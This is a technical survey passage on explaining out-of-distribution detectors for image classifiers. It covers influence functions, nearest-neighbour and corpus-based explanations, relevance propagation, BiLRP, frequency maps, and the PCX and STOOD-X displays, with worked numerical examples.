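Someone who sees a row of training images may assume that these are the images that taught the classifier its answer. Influence functions are designed to find such images. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls a training example influential if the model's behaviour would change significantly without it. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the change. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, give this formula for the influence of training example i on a test input:

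influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

The two g's are gradients, which describe how the model's error on the test input and on the training example would respond to small changes in its parameters. H describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters. An example has a large influence if it strongly shifts the parameters in a direction that affects the error on the test input. A neighbour only needs a feature vector similar to that of the test input.

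Mislabelled and unusual training examples often have large gradients because the model gets them wrong, so they can rank among the most influential examples for many different inputs. Barshan and colleagues found the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and only 4,869 different images filled those 50,000 places. In another test, a network predicted which language a surname came from. The most influential examples for the Russian name "Vasyukov" were Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese.

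RelatIF divides a training example's influence by that example's effect on the whole model. It returned Russian names ending in "kov" for the name "Vasyukov", and red cars of a similar shape for a red truck that a network had misclassified as a car. Ordinary influence functions can also return similar-looking examples. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the most influential images for a photograph of a samosa were other golden-brown, triangular samosas.

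The training examples nearest to an input can be almost entirely different from those that most influence the model's prediction. On CIFAR-10, Barshan and colleagues found an overlap of about 1%. They appear to have measured distance in pixels, so the overlap may be higher in feature space. They also removed single training images and retrained a simple digit classifier with the same random seed. Removing the most influential image raised the error measure on the test input by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour.

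Yadav and Chaudhuri ran a similar experiment with deep networks and feature-space neighbours. They removed between 1 and 20 neighbours of a CIFAR-10 test image and retrained the network, which changed its label for the image in 19% to 23% of cases. Removing influential images had almost the same effect, which they suggest may be because they searched for influential images among only 1,000 training examples. Removing a single neighbour out of 50,000 images changed 21% of the labels, while removing 20 changed 19%. This looks more like the normal randomness of retraining than an effect of the missing images. Retraining with nothing removed could test this, but they report no such result.

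A training image can affect a k-nearest-neighbour score in two ways. Its stored vector may be one of the input's nearest neighbours, and during training it helped shape the feature space in which the detector measures distances. Displaying the nearest neighbours shows only the first effect. If photographs of foxes on stony ground taught the network to associate stones with foxes, those photographs need not be the nearest neighbours of a new picture of stones. A developer who deletes the displayed neighbours and retrains the network may therefore leave the association in place.

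### When the training images are unavailable or private

Searching a large training set can be slow, and one solution is to keep only a sample. Sun and colleagues lost little accuracy when they kept 1% of the ImageNet images, but a sample that small could make the explanation much worse. About 12 of the roughly 1,200 training images in a class would remain, and the closest of these to the user's image would on average be about the 90th closest of the original 1,200.

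If the training set is not available, another set of examples can replace it. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) lets users choose this set, called the corpus. A doctor, for example, could choose patients they know. The method, SimplEx, approximates the input's feature vector as a weighted average of corpus vectors, and the examples with the largest weights serve as the explanation. The residual is the distance between the input's vector and the best such average. A large residual means the corpus cannot explain the input well.

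Crabbé and colleagues tested this on a model trained on American patients to predict death from prostate cancer. They mixed 100 American patients with 100 from Britain, where patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. With an American corpus, large residuals identified the British patients better than the nearest-neighbour methods they tested, though not perfectly.

They then imagined an American and a British doctor, each with a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the American corpus returned similar patients whom the model had classified correctly. In the British corpus, the model had also misclassified the most relevant patient. Given the same model and the same patient, the American doctor would have trusted the prediction and the British doctor would have doubted it.

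A large residual is therefore evidence that an input is new to the model only if the corpus represents the training data, as Crabbé and colleagues note. Even then, an input with a small residual can be far from every corpus example. Suppose the corpus vectors form two tight groups, at 0 and 10 on a line, and an input lies at 5. An equal mixture of the two groups reproduces the input exactly, so the residual is zero, but the nearest example is 5 units away. A k-nearest-neighbour detector might well flag this input.

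In other cases, the developer has the training images but is not allowed to show them, for example because they are medical scans. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that explanations by example can breach privacy when they reveal data points. The risk is especially clear with a neighbour search, because if someone submits an image from the training set, the search can return the same image at a distance of zero, which proves that the image was in the set.

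*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) measured how often training examples appear in their own explanations when influence functions return the five most influential examples. On average, a quarter of the training examples did, and for a set of hospital records, two thirds did. *SoK* (2023), a review of conflicts between privacy, fairness and interpretability, describes attacks that use each revealed example to find others and so reconstruct part of the training set.

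Hiding the images and showing only numbers may not be enough to protect privacy. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, knowing an input's distance from a decision boundary can help an attacker work out whether the input was in the training set. Stoica and colleagues' score is a distance of this kind, and they mention that other researchers have used counterfactual distance for such attacks.

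Some researchers replace the real images with altered or synthetic ones. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, separate the features that identify a patient from those that show the medical condition, and substitute a synthetic identity. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) generates synthetic examples for hospitals that train a model together without sharing their data.

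*Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires altered images shown as explanations to be intelligible, protect privacy and preserve the explanatory evidence. For a distance-based detector, one can check the last requirement by running the altered image through the network and measuring its distance from the input. If the original neighbour was 0.50 away and the altered version is 0.70 away, the search might never have selected the image the user sees.

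## How can a heatmap explain a novelty score?

A row of nearest neighbours leaves the user to work out which parts of an image made it unfamiliar, but a heatmap can mark those parts. Many OOD detectors come with no explanation, as Stoica and colleagues note, so a developer might use an existing heatmap tool. For the picture of stones, most such tools would mark the pixels that raised the classifier's score for "fox" rather than those that made the picture unfamiliar. To explain the warning, a heatmap has to divide the novelty score itself among the pixels.

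### Layer-wise relevance propagation

As LRP passes an output back through the layers, it divides each neuron's amount among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, write the rule as

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

Here R_j is the amount at neuron j, called its relevance, and z_ij is what the lower neuron i contributed to neuron j, usually the activation of neuron i times the weight of the connection.

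Suppose a "fox" score of 10 is the sum of 6 from neuron A and 4 from neuron B. Pixel 1 contributed 2 to neuron A and pixel 2 contributed 1, so LRP splits A's 6 into 4 and 2. The pixels contributed 1 and 3 to neuron B, so LRP splits B's 4 into 1 and 3. Each pixel ends up with 5, and the two add up to the original score of 10, which illustrates LRP's central property, conservation of the total. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, at each neuron, and relevance assigned to a bias never reaches a pixel.

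The map that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces depends on which number it starts from, which is easy to forget when a detector uses LRP internally. *NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP to detect unfamiliar images of the digestive tract. It calculates how much each neuron in the penultimate layer contributed to the classifier's output, then compares this pattern with the average pattern for each familiar class. The novelty score combines the distance to the closest class average, the relevance of the bias, and the size of the features that mattered least to the classifier.

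The detector's explanation is a set of heatmaps, one for each of the four neurons that matter most for a familiar class. On familiar images, these maps are strong and concentrated on anatomical landmarks, while on images of polyps and other conditions they are weak and diffuse. This contrast matters because the detector uses these neurons' relevances. However, each map shows which pixels supported the classifier's output through one neuron, not how much that neuron added to the novelty score. The display also leaves out the bias and the least important features.

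### Dividing a novelty score among examples and features

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses LRP to explain the novelty score of a simple detector called D2Neighbors. (A "Clever Hans effect" is a correct result reached for the wrong reason.) D2Neighbors looks for defects in manufactured products by comparing a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of defect-free products. It uses no classifier or learned feature space.

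For an input x and N training examples u_j, the detector first computes the squared distances d_j = ‖x − u_j‖². It then combines them into a soft minimum:

score = −(1/γ) × ln( (1/N) × Σ_j exp(−γ d_j) )

The soft minimum uses all the examples but gives much more weight to the near ones, and the setting γ controls how much more. An ordinary minimum would use only the nearest example.

The explanation has two steps. The first divides the score among the training examples in proportion to those weights:

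R_j = score × exp(−γ d_j) / Σ_i exp(−γ d_i)

The second divides each example's share among the input features. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences, one per feature, so each feature receives its fraction of that sum:

R_i = Σ_j R_j × (x_i − u_ji)² / d_j

In practice, the denominator also contains a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero when the input is identical to a training example.

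Suppose the input is x = (3, 1), the training examples are (1, 1) and (3, 4), and γ = 0.5. The input differs from the first example by 2 on feature 1 only, so the squared distance is 4. It differs from the second by 3 on feature 2 only, so the squared distance is 9. The average of the two weights is 0.0732, so the score is −2 × ln(0.0732), or about 5.23.

| Training example | Squared distance | Weight exp(−0.5 d) | Share of the score | Part on feature 1 | Part on feature 2 |
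|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.1353 | 4.83 | 4.83 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 9 | 0.0111 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | | 0.1464 | 5.23 | 4.83 | 0.40 |

The column of shares ranks the training examples by how much they matter to the score, and the bottom row is the heatmap. One calculation therefore produces both explanations, and both describe the score that the detector compares with its threshold. If a neighbour search and a heatmap tool run separately, their explanations might not both describe that score.

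### How to read the shares

Each training example's share of the novelty shows how much the detector relied on comparing the input with that example. The nearest example receives the largest share. A user could misread a share of 92% to mean that this example differs most from the input, or that removing it would lower the score. Removing it would actually raise the score from 5.23 to 9, because only the more distant example would be left.

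The feature shares are easy to misread too. Changing feature 1 from 3 to 1 would make the input identical to the first example, and changing feature 2 from 1 to 4 would make it identical to the second. Either change would lower the score to 1.38, although the map gives feature 2 only 8% of the novelty. The map shows how the input differs from the examples that are close to it now, so a user would need a counterfactual to learn which change would make the input familiar.

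An input identical to a training example still scores 1.38 because averaging over N adds the constant ln(N)/γ, or 1.39 here. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) uses a sum instead, which would give our input a score of 3.84. The constant doesn't change how inputs rank or the 92% and 8% shares, so the percentages are more meaningful than the amounts.

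The percentages depend on γ. With γ = 5, nearly all of the score goes to the nearest example and to feature 1. With γ = 0.01, the two examples receive 51% and 49%, and so do the features. For D2Neighbors, Kauffmann and colleagues set γ so that the shares are, on average, as spread out as if a quarter of the training images contributed equally. With 200 training images, a quarter is 50, so the few nearest images might account for little of the score, as with STOOD-X.

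With the k-nearest-neighbour detector, the explanation changes more abruptly with such settings, because the score is the distance to a single training example. In our example, k = 1 would put the whole explanation on feature 1, and k = 2 would put it all on feature 2. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem with nearest-neighbour classifiers by spreading the relevance over a band of neighbours around the one that determines the label. Doing the same for a detector would make the map more stable, but the map would include neighbours whose distances are not part of the score.

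### The same distances can explain a label differently

Bley and colleagues' method also shows how much a classifier's map and a detector's map can differ. Suppose the training example at (1, 1) is a fox and the one at (3, 4) is a wolf. A classifier that uses the single nearest neighbour labels our input "fox", because its squared distance from the wolf is 5 larger than from the fox. With one setting, their method divides this difference of 5 between the two features. Feature 1 receives −4 because the input matches the wolf on that feature and differs from the fox, while feature 2 receives +9 because the input matches the fox and differs from the wolf.

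| Output to explain | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label: why "fox" and not "wolf"? | −4 | +9 |
| Novelty score: why unfamiliar? | 4.83 | 0.40 |

The classifier's map marks feature 2 as the evidence for "fox", while the detector's map marks feature 1 as the source of the novelty. Both maps are accurate, and both use the same input, training examples and distances. A user who saw the classifier's map next to the warning would look for the problem in feature 2 instead of feature 1.

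### Why not simply measure how the score reacts?

Sensitivity analysis, a simpler way to make a heatmap, marks the features for which a tiny change would affect the score most. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, point out that this fails for an input halfway between groups of training data. If the only training examples lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the input lies at 5, a tiny step in either direction brings it closer to one example and further from the other. The soft minimum barely changes, so sensitivity analysis gives the feature no importance. Yet that feature is the only thing that makes the input unusual, and the two-step division gives it the whole score.

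Another approach is to delete features and see whether the score falls. But deleting a feature means replacing its value with another, which may itself be unusual. In the worked example, setting feature 2 to 0 raises the score from 5.23 to 6.38.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon also argue that familiar and unfamiliar inputs call for different explanations. If an input is identical to a training example, moving it in any direction would reduce its similarity to that example equally. No feature deserves more credit than another, so the natural explanation is the example itself. For an input very far from the data, its distance and direction from the data are more useful to know than which of two training examples is slightly closer. On this view, training examples best explain why a detector accepted an input, and heatmaps best explain why it flagged one. The argument is weaker for near-OOD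 inputs, which are still close to some training examples, because the user may learn something from seeing which ones.

### From distances in feature space back to pixels

D2Neighbors compares raw pixels, so the pixels' shares of its score already form a heatmap. Most OOD detectors measure distances between internal features, so an explanation must also trace the score back through the network. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues treat several kinds of detector as a sequence of up to three steps: extracting features, measuring distances and pooling the distances into a score. They can carry relevance through all three only if the detector measures distance from the origin of feature space, where every internal feature is zero. Some detectors do this because their developers train the network to place familiar inputs near the origin. Their score is a sum of squared internal features, and ordinary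 LRP can pass each term down to the pixels.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures distance from stored training vectors instead. Suppose an internal feature that responds to fox faces is 0 for the picture of stones and 5 for its nearest neighbour. This difference adds 25 to the squared distance. Ordinary LRP would divide the 25 among the pixels according to their contributions to the feature, but because the feature is 0, it has no contributions to use. The picture is unfamiliar partly because it lacks a fox's face, and a heatmap has no obvious place to show that.

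Some detectors avoid the problem by scoring each location separately. PatchCore, an industrial anomaly detector, computes features for each patch of an image and measures the distance from each patch to the nearest one in a bank of familiar patches. The image's score is the largest of these distances. If four patches have distances of 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 and 0.4, the score is 1.4, which comes from the third patch. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) uses similar patch distances to locate structural defects, without training another model for the explanation. A map of these distances is coarser than a pixel-level map, and it does not show what is unusual about a patch.

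A map of squared differences also does not show whether a value is too high or too low. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) describes a detector that measures how far an input stands out along many directions in feature space, and its explanations keep the sign. If the typical values are 1 and 2, our input (3, 1) is too high on feature 1 and too low on feature 2. Along a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8, the explanation assigns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to feature 1 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to feature 2. The detector itself measures a deviation of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, because the two features deviate in opposite directions. The amounts in the explanation therefore do not add up to the measured deviation, as LRP's would.

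### BiLRP: what two images have in common

A user looking at a retrieved neighbour may want to know why the network considers it similar to the input. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed BiLRP for this purpose. It explains a similarity measured as a dot product, which multiplies each internal feature of one input by the same internal feature of the other and adds up the results. BiLRP divides this total among *pairs* of input features, one from each input:

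1. For each internal feature, run LRP on both inputs to find how much each input feature contributed to it.
2. Multiply every contribution in the first input by every contribution in the second.
3. Add up the products for each pair over all the internal features.

Suppose a network has one internal feature, the sum of two input features. It is 4 for the input (3, 1) and 2 for the training example (1, 1), so the similarity, which is their product, is 8. LRP splits the 4 into 3 and 1, and the 2 into 1 and 1. Multiplying each part of the 4 by each part of the 2 gives 3, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. BiLRP needs to score pairs of input features because a network can match things in different places, such as an ear on the left of one photograph and an ear on the right of another. It usually shows the result as lines connecting parts of the two images.

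Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two sequences of six, and BiLRP recovered the matches more accurately than three simpler methods. They then applied it to an image classifier's internal features. It linked the eyes in two photographs of birds, and linked a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head in another pair. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers have since applied BiLRP to models that compare texts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used BiLRP to show that a medical image model matched X-rays partly by the text printed on them.

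Two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of pixels, so Eberle and colleagues group the pixels into larger blocks. They also compress the internal features to 100 dimensions to save computing time, so the explanation describes a slightly simplified version of the similarity.

BiLRP does not explain a novelty score, because an account of similarity is not an account of distance. If we use the two features directly, the dot product of our input (3, 1) with the example at (1, 1) is 4, and with the example at (3, 4) it is 13. The second example counts as more similar although it is further away, because dot products grow with the length of the vectors. Scaling all the vectors to length 1, as the k-nearest-neighbour detector does, removes this conflict. The similarities become 0.89 and 0.82, and the squared distances are

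d = 2 − 2 × similarity

or 0.21 and 0.36. The nearest example is now also the most similar one.

Even then, BiLRP divides up the 0.89 similarity between the two inputs, while the distance depends on the missing 0.11. For the picture of stones and a neighbouring photograph of a fox, BiLRP could show that the network matched the outline of a stone to the fox's back. That would help explain why the photograph was among the neighbours, but not why the picture was still too far from it.

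### Pixels and frequencies

A pixel map shows where an input differs from the training data but not what kind of difference it is. Suppose one image differs from its nearest training example by (1, 1) on two neighbouring pixels, so both are slightly too bright. Another differs by (1, −1), so one pixel is too bright and the other too dark. The squared differences are 1 and 1 in both cases, so the two pixel maps are identical. But the first difference is a smooth change, like a shift in lighting, and the second is a fine alternating pattern, like grain or noise.

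Frequencies capture this distinction. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe rapid changes from pixel to pixel. For two pixels, the low-frequency part of a difference (a, b) is (a + b)/√2 and the high-frequency part is (a − b)/√2. The first image has a squared low-frequency part of 2 and no high-frequency part, while the second has a squared high-frequency part of 2 and no low-frequency part. The squared parts add up to 2 for both images because the conversion preserves squared distances.

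Vielhaben and colleagues showed how to obtain such explanations from an existing model. They place a "virtual inspection layer" in front of it, which converts the input to frequencies and back. The model's input and output stay the same, but LRP can now go one step further and divide the relevance among frequencies. In one test, a classifier predicted a speaker's sex from a sound recording. A map of relevance over time revealed little because it was spread almost evenly across the loud parts. The frequency map showed that the classifier relied mainly on a pitch between 180 and 200 Hz and its overtones, which are typical of female voices.

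Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used the same technique to divide D2Neighbors' score among pixels and frequencies together. For training example j, pixel i and frequency k, the amount is

R_j × (x_i − u_ji) × v_ki × c_jk / d_j

where v_ki is the value of frequency pattern k at pixel i, and c_jk is the strength of that pattern in the difference between the input and the example. Adding up over all frequencies gives the ordinary pixel map, and adding up over all pixels gives the contribution of each frequency. They could also produce a separate pixel map for each band of frequencies. The values in these separate maps can be negative, unlike those in the full pixel map, because one frequency can partly cancel another at the same pixel.

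On photographs of industrial products, the pixel maps put most of the relevance on the defects, which would reassure an inspector. They also put some on the background but did not show why. The joint maps showed that the background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies, so the detector was reacting to fine detail unrelated to the defects. A developer might therefore try blurring the images slightly before scoring them. An inspector may find a frequency map harder to use, since it describes a property of the whole image rather than an object they can point to.

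### Learned difference maps

*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2022) computes the novelty score from a heatmap, whereas the methods above start with a score and derive a map from it. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, a decoder, to produce the heatmap from the classifier's internal features and predicted class.

The decoder needs examples of the maps it should produce. For familiar training images, the target is a blank map with zeros everywhere. For each OOD training image, Hornauer and Belagiannis construct the target as follows:

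1. Run the image through the classifier to get its predicted class and feature vector.
2. Among the familiar training images of that class, find the one with the closest feature vector.
3. Scale the pixel values of both images to between −1 and 1.
4. Subtract the OOD image from the familiar one, pixel by pixel. The result is the target map.

At test time, the decoder produces a map for the new image. Each pixel's strength is that of its strongest colour channel, and the novelty score is the average strength across all pixels. A map of four pixels with strengths 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.4, half of it from the first pixel.

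Unlike D2Neighbors and the k-nearest-neighbour detector, this method needs OOD images for training. Hornauer and Belagiannis used one for every five familiar images, so for a classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 they used 10,000 pictures from a large web collection. Performance dropped considerably with fewer, especially for one of the two networks they tested. They took the OOD test images from other datasets, so the decoder did not merely memorise the kinds of image it was trained on.

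On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 classifier, the decoder had an FPR95 of 15.4%, compared with 36.5% for the best of five other detectors. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it had 54.7%, compared with 61.1%, and the AUROCs were almost equal. Unlike the decoder, the other five detectors don't train on OOD images, so some of the decoder's advantage may come from the additional data.

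The decoder's map is the detector's main calculation, rather than an explanation of a separate detector. It is perfectly faithful in the sense that averaging it gives the novelty score. But users still cannot see why the decoder made a region bright, because that happened inside a second neural network, which would need its own explanation.

The decoder uses the feature vector and the predicted class to estimate the map, which Hornauer and Belagiannis describe as the difference from the closest familiar image. It does not search for such an image at test time, and its estimate may be wrong. A user who wants the actual difference could retrieve the closest training image and subtract it from the input, though the result might not match the decoder's map or its score.

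A blank map means that the decoder treats the image as familiar, not that its pixels match those of any training image. Two photographs of foxes can differ at nearly every pixel, for example because one animal stands on the left and the other on the right, but if both are familiar training images, the decoder learns to output zeros for both. For OOD images, the decoder learns to show the full pixel difference, including differences in position or lighting that have little to do with why the image is new.

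In the published examples, the decoder's maps for landscapes and textures are bright across the whole image, so a user learns little about what is unusual. Hornauer and Belagiannis got a more selective map from a horse photograph that they had strongly brightened. Most of the map lit up, but the horse's head stayed dark, as if it were still familiar. They measured how well the score separates familiar from OOD images, but presented the maps only as illustrations, without measuring whether the bright regions were the right ones.

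## What does a display of neighbours and per-feature maps together show?

An ordinary heatmap marks a region of an image but doesn't show what the network detected there. If a map for the label "fox" highlights a stone, the network may have responded to the stone's colour, outline or texture. Some displays therefore give each internal feature its own heatmap and add training images that contain the same feature. PCX and STOOD-X use these displays to explain why a detector accepted or flagged an input.

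### One heatmap for each internal feature

Both displays rely on concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP that Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class and pass its score back through the layers, as in LRP.
2. At a chosen layer, keep the relevance of one internal feature and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
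3. Pass the remaining relevance down to the pixels.

In the earlier LRP example, a "fox" score of 10 consisted of 6 from neuron A and 4 from neuron B, and each of two pixels received 5. CRP makes a separate map for each neuron. The map for A gives the pixels 4 and 2, and the map for B gives them 1 and 3. Adding the two maps pixel by pixel restores the ordinary heatmap, and summing the values in one map gives that neuron's contribution to the score.

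CRP adds reference images to show what a feature responds to. Older methods choose the images that activate the feature most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose those in which the feature contributed most to a class score, because a feature can be active without supporting the class. In a picture of a remote control, four features responded to the buttons. Two that represent round buttons supported the label "remote control", one that represents keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth had no effect.

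For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly marked the head. CRP separated features that the researchers named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and the dotted plumage mattered most. People choose these names by looking at the reference images, and a name may cover only part of what a feature does. For example, one feature that responded to the lettering of watermarks also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

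Achtibat and colleagues also tested the display with people. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image. Participants knew about the border and judged from an explanation whether it had affected a prediction. With CRP, they were right in 89.1% of the cases where the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the best of four ordinary heatmap methods, they were right in 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants nevertheless rated the CRP display as the least clear. The study tested explanations of a classifier's label, so it does not show whether CRP helps people understand an OOD warning.

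### PCX: comparing an input with typical feature use

Per-feature maps show which features a prediction used, but a user also needs to know whether this is normal for the class. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) add this comparison in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), has four steps:

1. For every training image of a class, calculate how much each internal feature contributed to the score for that class. Scale the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 100%.
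2. Treat each image's percentages as a point, and fit one or more bell-shaped clouds to the points of the class. The centre of each cloud is a prototype.
3. Calculate the percentages for a new input, and measure how well they fit the clouds of the predicted class.
4. Subtract the nearest prototype's percentages from the input's. A positive difference means that the network overused a feature, and a negative one that it underused it.

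The score in step 3 is the log-likelihood

score = log Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

where ν is the input's list of percentages, λ_i is the weight of cloud i, and N is the bell-shaped density with centre μ_i. The matrix Σ_i describes how much each feature varies within the cloud and which features vary together. This is an ID score.

A prototype is a typical pattern of feature use, and PCX displays the closest training image to illustrate it. One flamingo photograph scored slightly lower than usual. The comparison showed that water contributed more than in a typical flamingo picture and the colour red contributed less. A user can check both differences against the photograph.

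The largest differences do not always lower the score most, because the score also takes account of how much each feature normally varies. Suppose that three of a network's many features have these values for an input labelled "fox":

| Internal feature | Prototype | Input | Difference | Normal variation | (Difference ÷ variation)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox face | 20% | 10% | −10 | 10 | 1 |
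| Fur | 15% | 11% | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| Stones | 2% | 12% | +10 | 5 | 4 |

If the features vary independently and there is one prototype, these differences lower the score by half the sum of the last column, or 4.5. The face and the stones have equally large differences, but the stones lower the score four times as much. Fur has the smallest difference but lowers the score as much as the stones do. Dreyer and colleagues describe how to include this information, but in their examples they select the overused and underused features by the plain difference.

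The number of prototypes also affects what the user sees. PCX showed boats spraying water when it used one prototype for "fireboat", but separated boats that spray from boats that do not when it used four. More prototypes describe a class in more detail, but they change more when researchers fit them to a different part of the training data.

### How well does PCX detect OOD inputs?

Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with three established detectors. One uses the highest class probability, another, called Energy, combines all the class scores, and the third uses Mahalanobis distance. These are the average AUROCs across three networks and four OOD datasets:

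| Training data | PCX | Energy | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 98.0% | 87.4% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 99.1% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 84.3% |

PCX did best on the birds dataset and came second on the other two datasets. Much of its lead over Energy on birds comes from one network, on which Energy averaged only about 71%. On the other two networks, PCX led by roughly 3 points.

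Many of these OOD images, such as textures and rooms, look very different from the training data. In a harder test, the researchers fitted PCX to eight classes from one animal family, such as terriers or snakes, and used other classes from the same family as outliers. The AUROC, averaged over many layers, ranged from 70.9% to 82.8%, depending on the network. This average fell to between 54% and 61% when they used the features' activations instead of their contributions to the class score. Later layers generally did better. These results suggest that how a network uses its features may be a better sign of an unusual prediction than which features are present.

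PCX can also help explain a missed detection. An ImageNet classifier labelled a blurry OOD picture "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted it as in-distribution. A feature for blur contributed strongly both to this prediction and to a prototype of the class, because many training images of Windsor ties have a low resolution. A shared feature is the right kind of explanation here, since the user wants to know why the detector accepted the picture.

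Blur had the opposite effect in a low-resolution photograph of an ambulance. The classifier labelled the photograph correctly, but PCX marked it as an outlier because blur contributed far more than it did for the nearest ambulance prototype. PCX also flagged a correctly labelled ostrich behind a fence because the network relied too much on the fence and too little on the shape of the head. A user who sees these differences could reasonably keep the ostrich label, since the fence has no bearing on the bird's species.

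The nearest prototype may be a poor standard for comparison. PCX flagged a correctly labelled tiger cat asleep on a jaguar-patterned blanket, and its nearest prototype was a tiger. ImageNet contains many tigers mislabelled as "tiger cat", so the network had learned to treat tigers as typical of the class.

### A roof window mistaken for a car

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, applied PCX to a network that finds cars in drone images of floods. The network mistook a window on a roof for a white car. PCX marked the prediction as an outlier, and comparing it with the nearest prototype showed that the network had relied too heavily on a feature the researchers call "white vehicle side windows".

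This feature can explain both the label and the warning, because it supported the label "car" but accounted for an unusually large part of the evidence. The feature's map alone would show only where the network had found something like a car window. Comparison with the prototype also shows that a typical car prediction relies on this feature less.

A feature can also appear overused because other features are absent. Suppose side windows contribute 2 to the score of a typical car and everything else contributes 8, so the windows' share is 20%. If the roof window also contributes 2 through this feature but everything else contributes only 2, the share rises to 50%. The network then appears to overuse the side windows because the rest of the car is missing. This can happen whenever PCX scales the contributions to total 100%, as Dreyer and colleagues do. Showing the unscaled contributions as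 well would help the user tell whether the feature contributes more than usual or the others contribute less.

Heydari and colleagues fitted four prototypes to the training data: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry prototype covers 11% of the training examples, and they suggest warning users when a prediction is closest to it. Such a prediction may fit the training data well and still be unreliable, because the network had little clear evidence to learn from.

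The roof window is their only example of an outlier, and they give no detection rate. The network often makes mistakes. Its F1 score for cars, which reflects both missed cars and false detections, is 0.57 out of 1. It is unclear how many of these mistakes PCX would flag, or how many correct detections it would also flag.

### The STOOD-X display

Sevillano and colleagues combine per-feature maps with nearest neighbours, since their detector doesn't use prototypes. They construct the display as follows:

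1. Find the training images of the predicted class that are closest to the input in feature space.
2. Select the internal features that are most present in these images.
3. Use CRP to map each of these features in the input and in the neighbours.

The user then compares the maps. Sevillano and colleagues expect the user to find that an accepted input's features match those of its neighbours, and to be able to confirm that a flagged input's features provide no meaningful or comparable information. They also want the display to help users correct the detector's mistakes.

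Sevillano and colleagues published two examples, each showing two neighbours and three features. In the tench photograph (ID score 52%), the maps highlight the fish, the man's head and the background, and the same features appear in both neighbours. They regard the fish as a valid reason for the label and recommend ignoring the other two features.

In the picture of stones (ID score 2%), the features for a fox's face and back fall on the central stone. The third feature, which the neighbours share, falls on the background stones. Sevillano and colleagues consider this feature a learned bias that the user should report.

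### Do the shared features explain the scores?

Both displays show features that the input shares with its neighbours, but the detector accepted the tench and flagged the stones, so the shared features alone cannot explain the different decisions. As with BiLRP, they help explain why each picture is close to its neighbours, but not why it is not closer.

The display can easily leave out the features that separate the input from its neighbours, because it selects features that are present in the neighbours. Suppose a network has four internal features: fox face, fox back, stones and moss. Their values are (2, 1, 2, 4) for the input and (2, 1, 2, 0) for its nearest neighbour. The cosine similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. The display would show the face, the back and the stones, which match exactly. Without the moss, the two vectors would be identical and the distance would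 be zero. If we scale both vectors to length 1 and divide the squared distance among the features, moss accounts for 80% of it.

A feature that is strong in the neighbours but weak in the input could also cause a large distance. The display would include this feature, but the user might not notice that it is weak in the input, because heatmaps are often scaled to their own brightest point. A faint response to a fox's face can then look as bright as a strong one. The maps for the picture of stones show that the network detected both a fox's face and a fox's back. Sevillano and colleagues write that the picture has no similarities to the typical features of foxes, which is obvious to a person from the photographs but not from the maps. To explain the low score, the user would need to know how strong these features were in the picture and in its neighbours.

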